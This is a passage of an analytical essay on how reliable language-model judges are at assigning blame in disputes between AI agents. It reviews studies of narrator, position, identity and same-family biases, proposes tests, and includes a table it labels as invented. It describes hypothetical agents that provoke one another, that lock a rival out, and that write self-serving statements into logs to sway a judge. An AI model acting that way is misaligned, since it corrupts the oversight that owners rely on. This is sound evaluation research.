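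The lean towards complainants could also be a position effect, because the prompt always listed the complainant first. The study used the same layout for 104 car-insurance disputes, with the insurance company first and the customer second, even though the customer was the one seeking payment. Customers won 66% of those disputes, but Mistral, when asked directly, was right in only 44%. At least 23 of its errors must have favoured the company in disputes the customer had won. A lean towards the first-listed party would fit both results, while a lean towards whoever complains would fit only the earlier one. Swapping the parties in the prompt would be a simple test.

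In the cluster case, A's owner is the likely complainant because A was locked out. A judge that favoured complainants would favour the party that provoked the dispute. To test for this bias, the tester can change only the sentence identifying which owner asked for a ruling, keeping the log and the order of the names the same.

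## Do verdicts change with who tells the story and how the question is put?

The owner who asks for a ruling often also describes the conflict. A's owner might paste the cluster log into a chatbot and write "their agent locked mine out", or might send A's own transcript, in which A is "I" and B is an outsider. Either could produce a narrator effect, where the verdict depends on who tells the story. The most direct measurements of this effect come from disputes between people.

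### Calling one speaker "Me"

*Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (Farzi, Dietz and Carton, 2026) describes an experiment that changed only a speaker's name. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.) The experiment used Conversations Gone Awry, a collection of discussions between Wikipedia editors in which crowdworkers labelled personal attacks. The researchers kept the discussions with exactly one attack, which always came in the last message. Each discussion had an average of 3.1 participants.

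One version of each discussion showed the editors' usernames. The other versions replaced one speaker's username with "Me" and left the messages unchanged. The researchers asked four models whether the discussion ended in a personal attack, who made a personal attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. They asked both with the attack included and with the last message removed.

The table gives the share of answers that reported an attack or named the attacker.

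| Question | Attack shown? | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? | Yes | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made it? | Yes | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Yes | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Was there an attack? | No | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |
| Who made it? | No | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | No | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |

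Who narrated the log barely affected whether the models noticed an attack, but it did affect whom they blamed. With the attack shown, the models blamed the attacker 8.2 percentage points less often when the attacker was "Me". With the attack hidden, the drop was 9.9 points, which left the models barely above the 36.1% expected from random guessing.

When a model had correctly reported an attack, it blamed the attacker 67.7% of the time with usernames and 57.7% of the time when the attacker was "Me", so the models were not simply overlooking the attack.

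Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the verdicts that had blamed the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". With the attack hidden, 40.6% changed. These figures probably overstate the effect, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the researchers did not subtract that variation. On the yes-or-no question with the attack hidden, 17.1% of the correct answers changed even though the average moved by only 0.2 points. The drops of 8.2 and 9.9 points are safer estimates because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

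The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the results for blame with the attack shown:

| Model | Blamed the attacker, usernames only | Blamed the attacker as "Me" | Change (points) | Blamed "Me" when someone else attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 42.8% | −19.6 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 45.2% | −18.2 | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 56.8% | −3.1 | 21.1% |
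| gpt-4.1-mini | 77.9% | 75.8% | −2.1 | 13.8% |

Llama's and Qwen's verdicts strongly favored the narrator. Mistral's verdicts changed little with who told the story, but it was also the most likely to blame an innocent narrator, so its consistency doesn't indicate good judgment. gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts also changed little, and they were the most accurate.

The researchers suggest two causes, which they did not test. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and people may prefer answers that take their side. Models also learn from online accounts of disputes, in which the narrator is usually in the right.

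### Why an innocent narrator seems to help

The models blamed the attacker more often when another speaker was "Me". Most of this increase probably comes from elimination rather than better judgment. If only two people are arguing and the model avoids blaming "Me", the attacker is the only option left.

When a discussion has more speakers, a model that avoids naming "Me" still has several candidates left, so making an innocent speaker "Me" should help less, and it did. When the models could see the attack and had to say who made it, this change raised their accuracy by 13.1 points in discussions between two people but lowered it by 0.7 points with six. When the attack was hidden, the gain fell from 16.2 points with two people to 1.1 with six.

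Ruling out the narrator's side matters most in a dispute between two agents, because it leaves only one agent to blame. Suppose A is to blame in 50 logs and B in 50 others, and a judge never blames the narrator's agent. If A's owner tells all 100 stories, the judge blames B every time and is right only in the 50 logs where B is to blame. A tester who collected only those 50 would think the judge was perfect. Real models are less extreme, since in two-person discussions with the attack shown, they wrongly named "Me" as the attacker 21.7% of the time.

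### Problems with the Wikipedia test

Three of the four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fourth, gpt-4.1-mini, dates from 2025. Its different results suggest that larger or newer models may be less affected, but one model isn't enough to establish this.

The labels are a more serious problem. They record who made the attack, which Farzi and colleagues use as a proxy for who is most to blame. If one editor goaded another for ten messages and the second finally swore, a judge that blamed the first editor would be marked wrong. When the last message is hidden, the label refers to an attack that is not in the text, so there may be no reason to blame the future attacker.

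The attack also always comes last. A program that named the last speaker without reading anything would score 100% when the attack is shown, while the best model scored 77.9% on blame and 86.2% on identifying the attacker. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge a log in which the decisive act could be anywhere.

The narrator effect is more secure, because the label and the messages are the same in every version. But "Me" is an odd name, which a model might interpret as the user or itself, and replacing a username also removes whatever it suggested about the editor. A version with a neutral name such as "Editor 3" would have separated these influences. "Me" is also always the last option in the published example prompts. Making the innocent speaker "Me" moved the attacker from second place to first, so position may have contributed to that result, but the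 order did not change when the attacker became "Me".

### Telling the story without asking for a verdict

Newer models also soften their judgments for the person they are talking to. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked the models to comment on the narrator's actions, using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. They then sent each post with no instructions, as if the user had written it. GPT-4.1 classified whether each reply implied that the narrator had acted wrongly.

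In the second condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its judgments against the narrator, GPT-5 dropped 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama changed 4.0% of its favourable judgments to unfavourable ones, and Claude changed none.

These figures are much larger than gpt-4.1-mini's 2.1 points on the Wikipedia discussions, but they measure something different, because the second condition both made the user the narrator and removed the request for a judgment. A reply that offered sympathy but no verdict counted as finding no fault. The result describes well what happens when an owner complains to a chatbot about the other agent, but a judge with written instructions and a list of permitted answers is closer to the first condition.

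Li and colleagues also added a sentence about the user's recent mood to the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Describing the user as lonely raised the share of judgments that disappeared by another 12.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the mood.

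Some chatbots keep notes about their users and add them to later conversations. A judge's input could therefore accidentally mention that an agent's owner is lonely, which is not evidence about who escalated a dispute between two agents.

### Retelling the same dispute

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept the request for a verdict and changed the story's form. They collected 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven edited versions of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the originals and the edits, giving about 129,000 judgments of edited posts. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that the post lacked necessary information.

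A flip is a verdict that differs from the one the model gave most often in three runs on the original post. Surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The models' verdicts varied between runs on 8.3% of posts even when nothing had changed, so surface edits had no visible effect.

Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%. There were two such edits:

- The first-person version kept the narrator but removed all references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts.
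- The third-person version called the narrator "the main person" and described the events neutrally. It flipped 27.3%.

Only the second edit removed the narrator's voice, yet the first caused nearly as many flips. One likely reason is that van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the list of answers along with the story. For the original posts, the models chose from the forum's abbreviations, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the third-person versions, they chose from labels such as "Main_At_Fault". A model may be less likely to choose a label that calls someone an asshole than one that says the main person is at fault. The 24.3% therefore mixes the effects of the story's voice, the forum's slang and the answer labels. The 6-point difference between the two edits is a better, though still rough, estimate of the effect of removing the narrator's voice.

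The direction of the verdict changes fits a mild preference for the narrator. When a change in point of view changed whether the narrator was to blame, the verdict went from clearing the narrator to blaming them in 1,852 cases and the other way in 1,254.

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped much more often than verdicts that blamed only the other party. Edits were most likely to change a model's verdict on posts where its verdict also varied between identical runs. The cluster dispute, where both agents did something objectionable, is probably one of these unstable cases.

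### Defending oneself and citing others

The remaining six edits added a line meant to persuade the judge, and together they flipped 10.8% of verdicts, only slightly more than repetition did. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 4.3 points when the narrator reported that most people thought they had overreacted. It also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong.

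In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models said no one was. After an edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic.

Judges may not always side with the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. A's owner might therefore get a less favourable verdict by adding "our agent acted entirely properly" to the cluster log than by sending it without comment. Nobody has tested this with agents, or with an agent that writes such lines on purpose.

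Some of the added lines are also relevant evidence. A judge that believes "They've done this kind of thing before" has a reason to be harsher on the other party. A Reddit post gives the judge no way to check the narrator's claim, but earlier entries in a conflict log might confirm or contradict it.

### Changing the instructions and the answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the instructions separately by varying the prompt and keeping the posts unchanged. In the standard prompt, they asked the model for a verdict and then an explanation. In a second version they asked for the explanation first, and in a third they moved the instructions into the system message. In all three, they told the model to choose from a fixed list of verdicts.

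The table shows how many verdicts on 100 unedited posts differed from those under the standard prompt. The first column shows how often each model's verdicts changed between runs on the full set of posts with the same prompt.

| Model | Nothing changed | Explanation first | Instructions in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
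| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable of the four models, but moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. A tester who ran one prompt three times would have wrongly concluded that its verdicts were stable. On a larger sample of 1,200 posts, most of them edited, verdicts from the structured prompts agreed 67.6% of the time (kappa 0.55).

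The researchers conclude that the prompt affects verdicts more than anything else they varied. Their sample exaggerates this effect because they chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's answers. Only a quarter were therefore posts where GPT-4.1 had blamed the other party alone. Across the full collection, the models gave that verdict 55.6% of the time, and it was by far the most stable. The point-of-view tests used the full collection, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the choice of sample can't explain a change as large as 39% in a model that hardly varies by itself.

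The prompt format also affected how often the models blamed only one side. They did so in 71.0% of verdicts under the standard prompt, 67.2% when they explained before giving a verdict, and 78.8% when the instructions were in the system message. An owner who wanted B named as the sole culprit would prefer the system-message version, but the experiment doesn't show which prompt gives the most accurate verdicts, because it didn't compare the verdicts with a correct answer.

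A fourth prompt consisted of the post alone. The models wrote free-form advice, and a separate model sorted it into the five categories. In 55% of cases, the verdict differed from the one given under the standard prompt. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, while 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict at all. The sorting was unreliable, since the sorting model agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of a small sample. The raters and the model agreed much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is more trustworthy than the 55% figure. The fall also resembles what Li and colleagues found when they sent posts without a question.

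Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the same kind of test. The visible reasoning of three of these models contained more signs of double-checking on disputes where the verdict was unstable. The checking probably reflects how hard those disputes were, but it did not make the verdicts consistent.

Different questions about the cluster log can reasonably get different verdicts, but moving the same question to another part of the prompt should not change the verdict. If a judge answers "B" in one layout and "both" in the other, its owner can choose the verdict by choosing the layout.

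### Who the parties are

Verdicts can also depend on the identity of the people in a dispute. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 two-party disputes from r/AmItheAsshole. Each dispute was rewritten in four versions, covering every combination of a male or female narrator and a male or female other party. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

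Changing one person's gender flipped from 5.2% (Llama-3.1-70B) to 19.1% (Qwen-32B) of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of these flips favoured women. Some flips are random, since the models also varied a little between identical runs, but random flips should favour men and women equally. Flips favouring women outnumbered those favouring men by 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons.

The gender of the other party mattered more than the gender of the person being judged. The odds that the models blamed the narrator fell by 9% to 52% when the narrator was a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other party was a woman. In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because of the rent and the debt. Three of the four models found no fault when both partners were men, but blamed him when his partner was a woman.

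A ninefold increase in the odds of blame usually has a smaller effect than it sounds, because most posts are so clear that a change of gender would not reverse the verdict. Odds are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame. If a model has a 1% chance of blaming a particular narrator, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises that chance to about 8.5%.

In disputes between romantic partners, changing one person's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romance. In all four models, the odds of blame were still about two to four times higher when the other party was female.

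Software agents have no gender, but people give them names such as "Alice" and "Max", and their owners may appear in the log. If the pattern carries over, the identity of the harmed party could affect the verdict more than that of the accused. A tester who varied only the accused agent's name would then miss most of the effect.

A source's stated nationality can have a similar influence, at least when models judge opinions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. They presented each statement without a source and with each of nine sources, including "a person from China" and particular AI models, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

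When no source was given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek's reasoning model had the largest drop, 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. It gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that someone from China should be expected to support the official position.

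That is a judgment about whether the opinion suits the speaker, which should not affect a rating of the argument. A conflict judge might make the same kind of mistake by interpreting an ambiguous cancellation as bad behavior because the agent came from a certain country or company. But agreeing with a political statement is a different task from assigning blame, so the size of the effect may differ.

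### Text from the judge's own model family

A party's identity can also influence a judge even if the log doesn't include names, because models differ in how they write. This matters when the judge and one of the agents come from the same developer, as when GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the Hugging Face attack.

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these possibilities by comparing judges on the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

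self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In simulated conversations with patients, this self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the preference by only about 0.09 places, so hiding names does not fix it.

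The preference can extend to other models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of older open models compare answers in pairs. The answers from a judge's own family always came from a model other than the judge. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting ties as half a win.

| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference (points) |
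|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing how often a judge chooses its own family's answers with how often it chooses other families' would have been misleading, because the difference also reflects answer quality. The Qwen judge chose Qwen's answers 62% of the time and other families' answers 46% of the time on average. More than half of that 16-point difference reflects quality, since the other judges also favored Qwen's answers. The same comparison makes Yi's judge look unbiased, because Yi's answers are weaker, which offsets the judge's preference for them.

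Familiarity may explain part of the preference. On average, each token in an answer from a model in their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges as a token in another family's answer. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this association doesn't prove that predictable text causes the preference.

Other results are less consistent. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant own-family preference in any of three families.

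All these studies concern the quality of answers. The closest to judging misconduct is *CAREBench* (2026), which tests whether models respond safely on matters of child safety. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each judged whether responses were unacceptable. Judges were modestly less likely to rate a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. In a dispute, the corresponding error would be to read a taunt from a model in the judge's own family as ordinary bluntness.

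A tester can check whether judges favor models from their own family by giving several judges the same logs. Suppose A runs on a Claude model and B on a GPT model. Out of 100 logs, the Claude judge blames A in 40, the GPT judge in 50, and a judge from a third family in 47. Family preference could explain the ten-log gap between the Claude and GPT judges, but so could a general difference in how they weigh provocation. To tell these apart, the tester could rerun the disputes with A on GPT and B on Claude. If the Claude judge then becomes harsher on A and the GPT judge more lenient, relative to the third judge, family preference is the better explanation.

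## Do judges blame the first openly aggressive act and overlook the provocation?

A provocation should often change who is to blame, unlike the order of the names, who narrates the dispute or who developed the agents. A judge can therefore also err by giving the same verdict with or without a provocation. The fixation hypothesis predicts that when one party provokes another with a permitted or mildly worded act, and the other responds with an open attack, the judge will blame the attacker about as much as it would have without the provocation.

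A judge that blames B in the cluster case may be right, because B broke the rules by locking A out, and many people would blame B even after reading about the cancellations. The judge shows fixation on the lockout only if removing A's second cancellation and taunt from the log would hardly change its verdict. Even then, giving provocation so little weight is a mistake only if the owners wanted it to count, because a judge told to name whoever committed the first openly aggressive act doesn't need to consider provocation.

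Three different errors could produce fixation:

- The judge misses the provocation, for instance by reading step 3 as routine business.
- The judge notices the provocation but gives it no weight.
- The judge settles on a verdict early, and later evidence doesn't change it.

Settling on a verdict early makes a judge fixate on the attack only if it reads about the attack before the provocation. A judge that read the cluster log in order and settled at step 3 would blame A. But a judge might see the lockout first if A's owner began a complaint with it and attached the log afterwards, or if a search through a long log returned the most hostile entries first.

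### Missing a mild provocation

Models are much worse at detecting hostility when its wording is polite. To build *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used a model to extract the conclusion of each of 16,426 hateful social-media posts, such as that a certain group should be expelled. They then generated an argument that supports each conclusion without stating it, and selected 4,745 for the test. Each argument presents only a widely shared value, such as keeping the community safe, and a claim that the group threatens it. They also made two other versions of the arguments, one with a coded term in place of the group's name and one rewritten as a casual post with disclaimers and insinuations.

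The table shows how often systems classified the posts as hateful.

| | Original post | Conclusion unstated | Group's name coded | Disclaimers and insinuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Average of all 12 systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Part of the decline comes from the posts themselves. When three people checked a sample of 500 cases, at least two of them could infer a hostile view from 85% of the posts with an unstated conclusion, but from only 64% of those with disclaimers. GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is not far below what a careful human reader would flag, but DeepSeek's 24.6% is far below it. The test included no harmless posts, so a system that called everything hateful would have scored 100%.

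Su and colleagues then gave three small models the missing step in the argument, for example that the group harms the community. On the posts with disclaimers, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models could recognise hostility but had failed to infer the missing step. But the added sentence is also more openly hostile than the rest of the post, which would by itself make detection easier.

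Recognizing a provocation in a log requires a different inference, because the judge has to connect two entries. "Plan better." is rude because of what B had just asked for. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. GPT-4 wrote quarrels between friends, relatives and partners, with instructions to keep the hostility subtle. People rated how problematic each message was in 120 of the dialogues, and the study tested how well three models predicted the ratings.

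With only the message as input, the models' F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, were between 41.6 and 43.8. Adding the conversation raised the scores by 1.4 to 8.9 points, but the predictions were still poor. The people also agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.34 to 0.44), so even a very good model could not have scored close to 100.

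Mild messages also give some indication of whether a dispute will get worse. Justine Zhang and colleagues originally collected the Wikipedia discussions in Conversations Gone Awry in 2018 to test whether a program could predict a personal attack from the messages before it. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on a larger collection of the same kind, with 19,578 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Half of these discussions ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility, and the models never saw the last comment of any discussion.

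After training on the task, the most accurate model, Gemma 2 9B, correctly predicted the outcome of 71.0% of the discussions. It predicted hostility in 76.1% of those that turned hostile and in 34.2% of those that didn't. So models can detect tension before an open attack, but they also raise many false alarms. The forecasts don't identify who caused the tension. A model could predict trouble from steps 1 to 3 of the cluster log and still attribute it to B's temper.

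### Noticing the provocation but giving it no weight

A judge can list evidence and then ignore it in its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that assessed factual claims and could answer that the evidence conflicted. In one test, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. Some verdicts favored one side when the correct answer was "conflicting". The judge's own list included evidence for the other side in 27 of 58 such verdicts (47%) for one open model and 13 of 37 (35%) for another. The rates for the other judges were higher.

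Similarly, a judge of the cluster log could write that A had taunted B and then blame only B, without explaining why the taunt didn't matter. But with blame, a one-sided verdict can be correct even when there is evidence on both sides, because a judge can take a provocation seriously and still conclude that it excuses nothing. The explanation alone therefore can't show whether the judge gave the provocation any weight.

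Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring this by writing two backstories for each dialogue, one that made a character's behaviour more understandable and one that made it look worse. For example, a mother who tells her daughter to spend more time at home may be grieving in one backstory and controlling in the other. Different people read the two versions, and those who saw the unfavourable backstory rated the same character's messages as more problematic. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations for single messages and 0.55 for the character's communication overall.

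The models did not use the backstories as well as people did. Favourable backstories raised their F1 scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Unfavourable ones raised GPT-4o's score by 2.6 points but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 8.0 and Llama 4's by 15.4. The drops show that these two models used the history, but in a way that moved their ratings further from people's. A judge could likewise respond to A's provocation by becoming harsher on the wrong party.

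Vinokur and Ajzen also reported in 1982 that people in psychological experiments saw prior events in a causal chain as more important than immediate ones, which they called a causal primacy effect. If this effect applies here, people would see A's cancellation as an important cause of the lockout, though they might still blame B more.

People are biased about where a chain of actions starts. Swann, Pelham and Roberts described in 1987 how people divide an interaction into pairs of a cause and a reply, and how they divide it differently depending on whether they see themselves as acting or reacting. Researchers who want to compare a language-model judge with people should therefore ask people with no stake in the dispute.

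### Settling on a verdict early

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) split 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole into short pieces and showed them one at a time to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each piece, it measured the probability each model gave to the narrator being at fault, averaging over both orders of the answer options to cancel position effects.

In one condition, the model only read the pieces. In the other, a second model played the narrator and told the story in conversation, while the tested model replied as an adviser. Models gave the narrator a lower probability of being at fault when advising than when only reading. This gap was largest early, when the pieces were mostly background. On posts where the narrator was at fault, the evidence against them came mainly towards the end. As it arrived, the larger models became less biased, but the smaller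 ones tended to stay biased. Even at the end, the conversation increased the models' errors on these posts.

This suggests that small models are more likely to settle on a judgment early, but the early bias came from talking to the narrator. In the experiment, no model saw an open attack before learning what had provoked it.

A model's own replies may make an early view harder to abandon. When one narrator apologised, Llama 3B told them they had done nothing wrong, although the evidence suggested otherwise, and this reply was part of the model's input at the next turn. A judge that comments on each log entry in turn would also have its earlier comments in its input when it gives a verdict.

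Nobody can calculate exactly how much each piece of a Reddit story should change a verdict, so Samanta and colleagues also used coins. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after n heads in t flips,

probability that the next flip is heads = (n + 1) / (t + 2)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, the estimated probability of heads is 76/102, or about 74.5%. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. In the cluster log, a judge that overreacts to the lockout could reach the same verdict as one that misses the provocation. A larger model might therefore show fixation even if it doesn't settle on a verdict early.

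The forecasting models in Tran and colleagues' comparison also revised their early predictions. By the end of the discussions, Gemma 2 had withdrawn about half of its false alarms and about one in six of its correct ones. At each step, the models received the conversation so far but not their earlier forecasts. A judge could likewise reread all the evidence, without seeing its earlier verdicts, whenever more of the log becomes available.

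Keeping a first verdict isn't always a mistake. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing jurors kept their verdicts in about 70% to 80% of cases after hearing the defendant's statement. The paper cites an experiment in which about 66% to 75% of human jurors kept their first opinion. But an emotional plea may contain no new facts, so many of these jurors may have been right to keep their verdicts. A test for fixation needs later material that should change the verdict, such as A's second cancellation.

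The early verdict can also come from someone else. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could inspect a database to check whether an agent had moved its contents correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it deferred to a false note from a supposed expert and failed the agent. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports Temkit's finding that whether the earlier part of a conversation was positive or negative shifted 12 models' later judgments of the same item, most of all when the models were uncertain. So if A's owner opens with "their agent attacked ours", that sentence could still affect the judge's verdict after the judge has read step 3.

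### Evidence against the hypothesis

Some models respond when a dispute gets worse, even without one dramatic act. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, used 1,782 role-played disputes in which a buyer and a seller argued about a basketball jersey. After each exchange, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how much the situation called for a mediator. Its average rating was 5.5 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.2 in those the parties resolved. The ratings were also higher when participants reported more frustration with each other.

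GPT-4 was therefore responding to more than isolated insults. But each average includes the last exchanges, when a deadlock may have been obvious, and Hale and colleagues didn't ask the model who was responsible. A mediator can recognise that two people need help without deciding who started the quarrel, but assigning blame requires that decision.

The wording of the question can also push a judge towards earlier events. When a GPT-4o judge looked for the decisive step in failed airline runs, it often chose one of the first two. A judge with the same habit would blame A for the first cancellation in the cluster log, which may have been reasonable. In the Wikipedia results, the models blamed the attacker more often when they could see the attack. Fixation could explain this, but so could accurate judging, since the attack is strong evidence against whoever made it.

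Results from human quarrels may not carry over well to agents. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had pairs of models act out the jersey dispute and measured anger with an automatic classifier. The models expressed more anger than people, about 1.6 times as much for GPT-4.1 and 2.3 times as much for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their anger varied less from one dispute to another. Among people, a furious reply is some evidence that the other side did something to deserve it, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from an agent that would have been nearly as angry anyway. A judge might also find a mild provocation harder to notice in a log where both agents sound angry throughout.

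### Testing the hypothesis with four versions of a log

An experiment on the cluster log would need to vary whether A provoked B separately from how aggressive B's reply sounded. The tester should first delete A's "Go ahead." so that step 3 is the only provocation left to vary.

In two versions, A cancels B's next booking at step 3 and writes "Plan better." In the other two, A leaves the next booking alone and writes "Sorry, I need the slot." B's threat is either blunt ("Give my slot back or I'll block you") or mild ("Please return my slot, or I will have to block your access"). B then locks A out in all four versions. People should check beforehand that B is threatening the same action in both messages, because a mild version that sounded like an empty warning would change the facts as well as the tone.

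The invented results below show how often three judges might name B as the one who escalated.

| | Blunt reply, provocation kept | Blunt reply, provocation removed | Mild reply, provocation kept | Mild reply, provocation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60% | 92% | 58% | 90% |
| Judge 2 | 90% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Judge 3 | 90% | 92% | 60% | 90% |

Keeping A's provocation in the log lowers the blame that Judge 1 assigns to B by 32 points. For Judge 2, the provocation makes a difference of only 2 points, however B words its reply. For Judge 3, it makes a difference of 30 points when B is polite but only 2 when B is blunt. Judge 3 fits the hypothesis best, because B's open aggression seems to make it overlook the provocation.

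Measuring a 2-point difference takes many runs. With 200 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 90% and 92% would be roughly −4 to +8 points, so the provocation might matter more than it seems. With 2,000 runs of each, the interval would be about 0 to 4 points. Spreading those runs over many disputes would be better, since repeating a single log shows only how the judge handles that log.

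The tester should also ask the judge for shares of blame. A judge might name B nearly every time because of the lockout but assign it 60% of the blame with the provocation and 85% without it. If the tester recorded only the named culprit, this judge would look like Judge 2.

To find out why the provocation barely affects Judge 2, the tester can ask it in a separate conversation which of each party's actions before the threat made a hostile reply more likely. If it mentions the second cancellation in only 30% of runs, it is probably missing the provocation. If it does so in 95% of runs, it notices the provocation but gives it little weight. The question may prompt the judge to notice a provocation it would otherwise have overlooked, so the 95% result would be weaker evidence than the 30% result.

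A judge may identify the provocation but apply a rule under which it doesn't count. The tester can check by adding a rule to the instructions, for example that a permitted act counts as escalation if the party didn't need to do it and could foresee a hostile reply. If the share of runs blaming B then drops from 90% to 60%, Judge 2 can weigh provocation when told to. If the share stays near 90%, Judge 2 is either failing to apply the rule or finding that A's act doesn't meet it.

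A test for early verdicts varies the order in which the judge receives the evidence. In half of the runs, the judge first reads the threat and the lockout, gives a provisional verdict, and then reads the earlier entries. In the other half, it reads the same entries in their original order, again giving a provisional verdict partway through. Every entry keeps its timestamp, so the judge has the same facts by the end of either version. If its final verdict blames B in 90% of the runs that began with the threat and the lockout and in 62% of the others, the order has affected the verdict. Repeating the test without the provisional verdict would show whether committing to an answer made the judge less likely to change it.

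Finally, people who don't know either owner should read the same four versions. If they blame B in 88% of cases with the provocation and 91% without it, Judge 2's verdicts match theirs, and Judge 1 gives the provocation more weight than people do.

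## Can the provocateur influence the judge?

A party that expects a judge to read the log can try to influence the judge through its conduct and its statements. During the dispute, it can stay polite and within the rules while making a hostile reply likely. It can also write statements for later readers of the log, such as justifications of its own acts, complaints, or claims about the other party's motives. In the cluster log, A's second cancellation is conduct, and a note beside it claiming that A's job was urgent would be a statement.

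### Provoking within the rules

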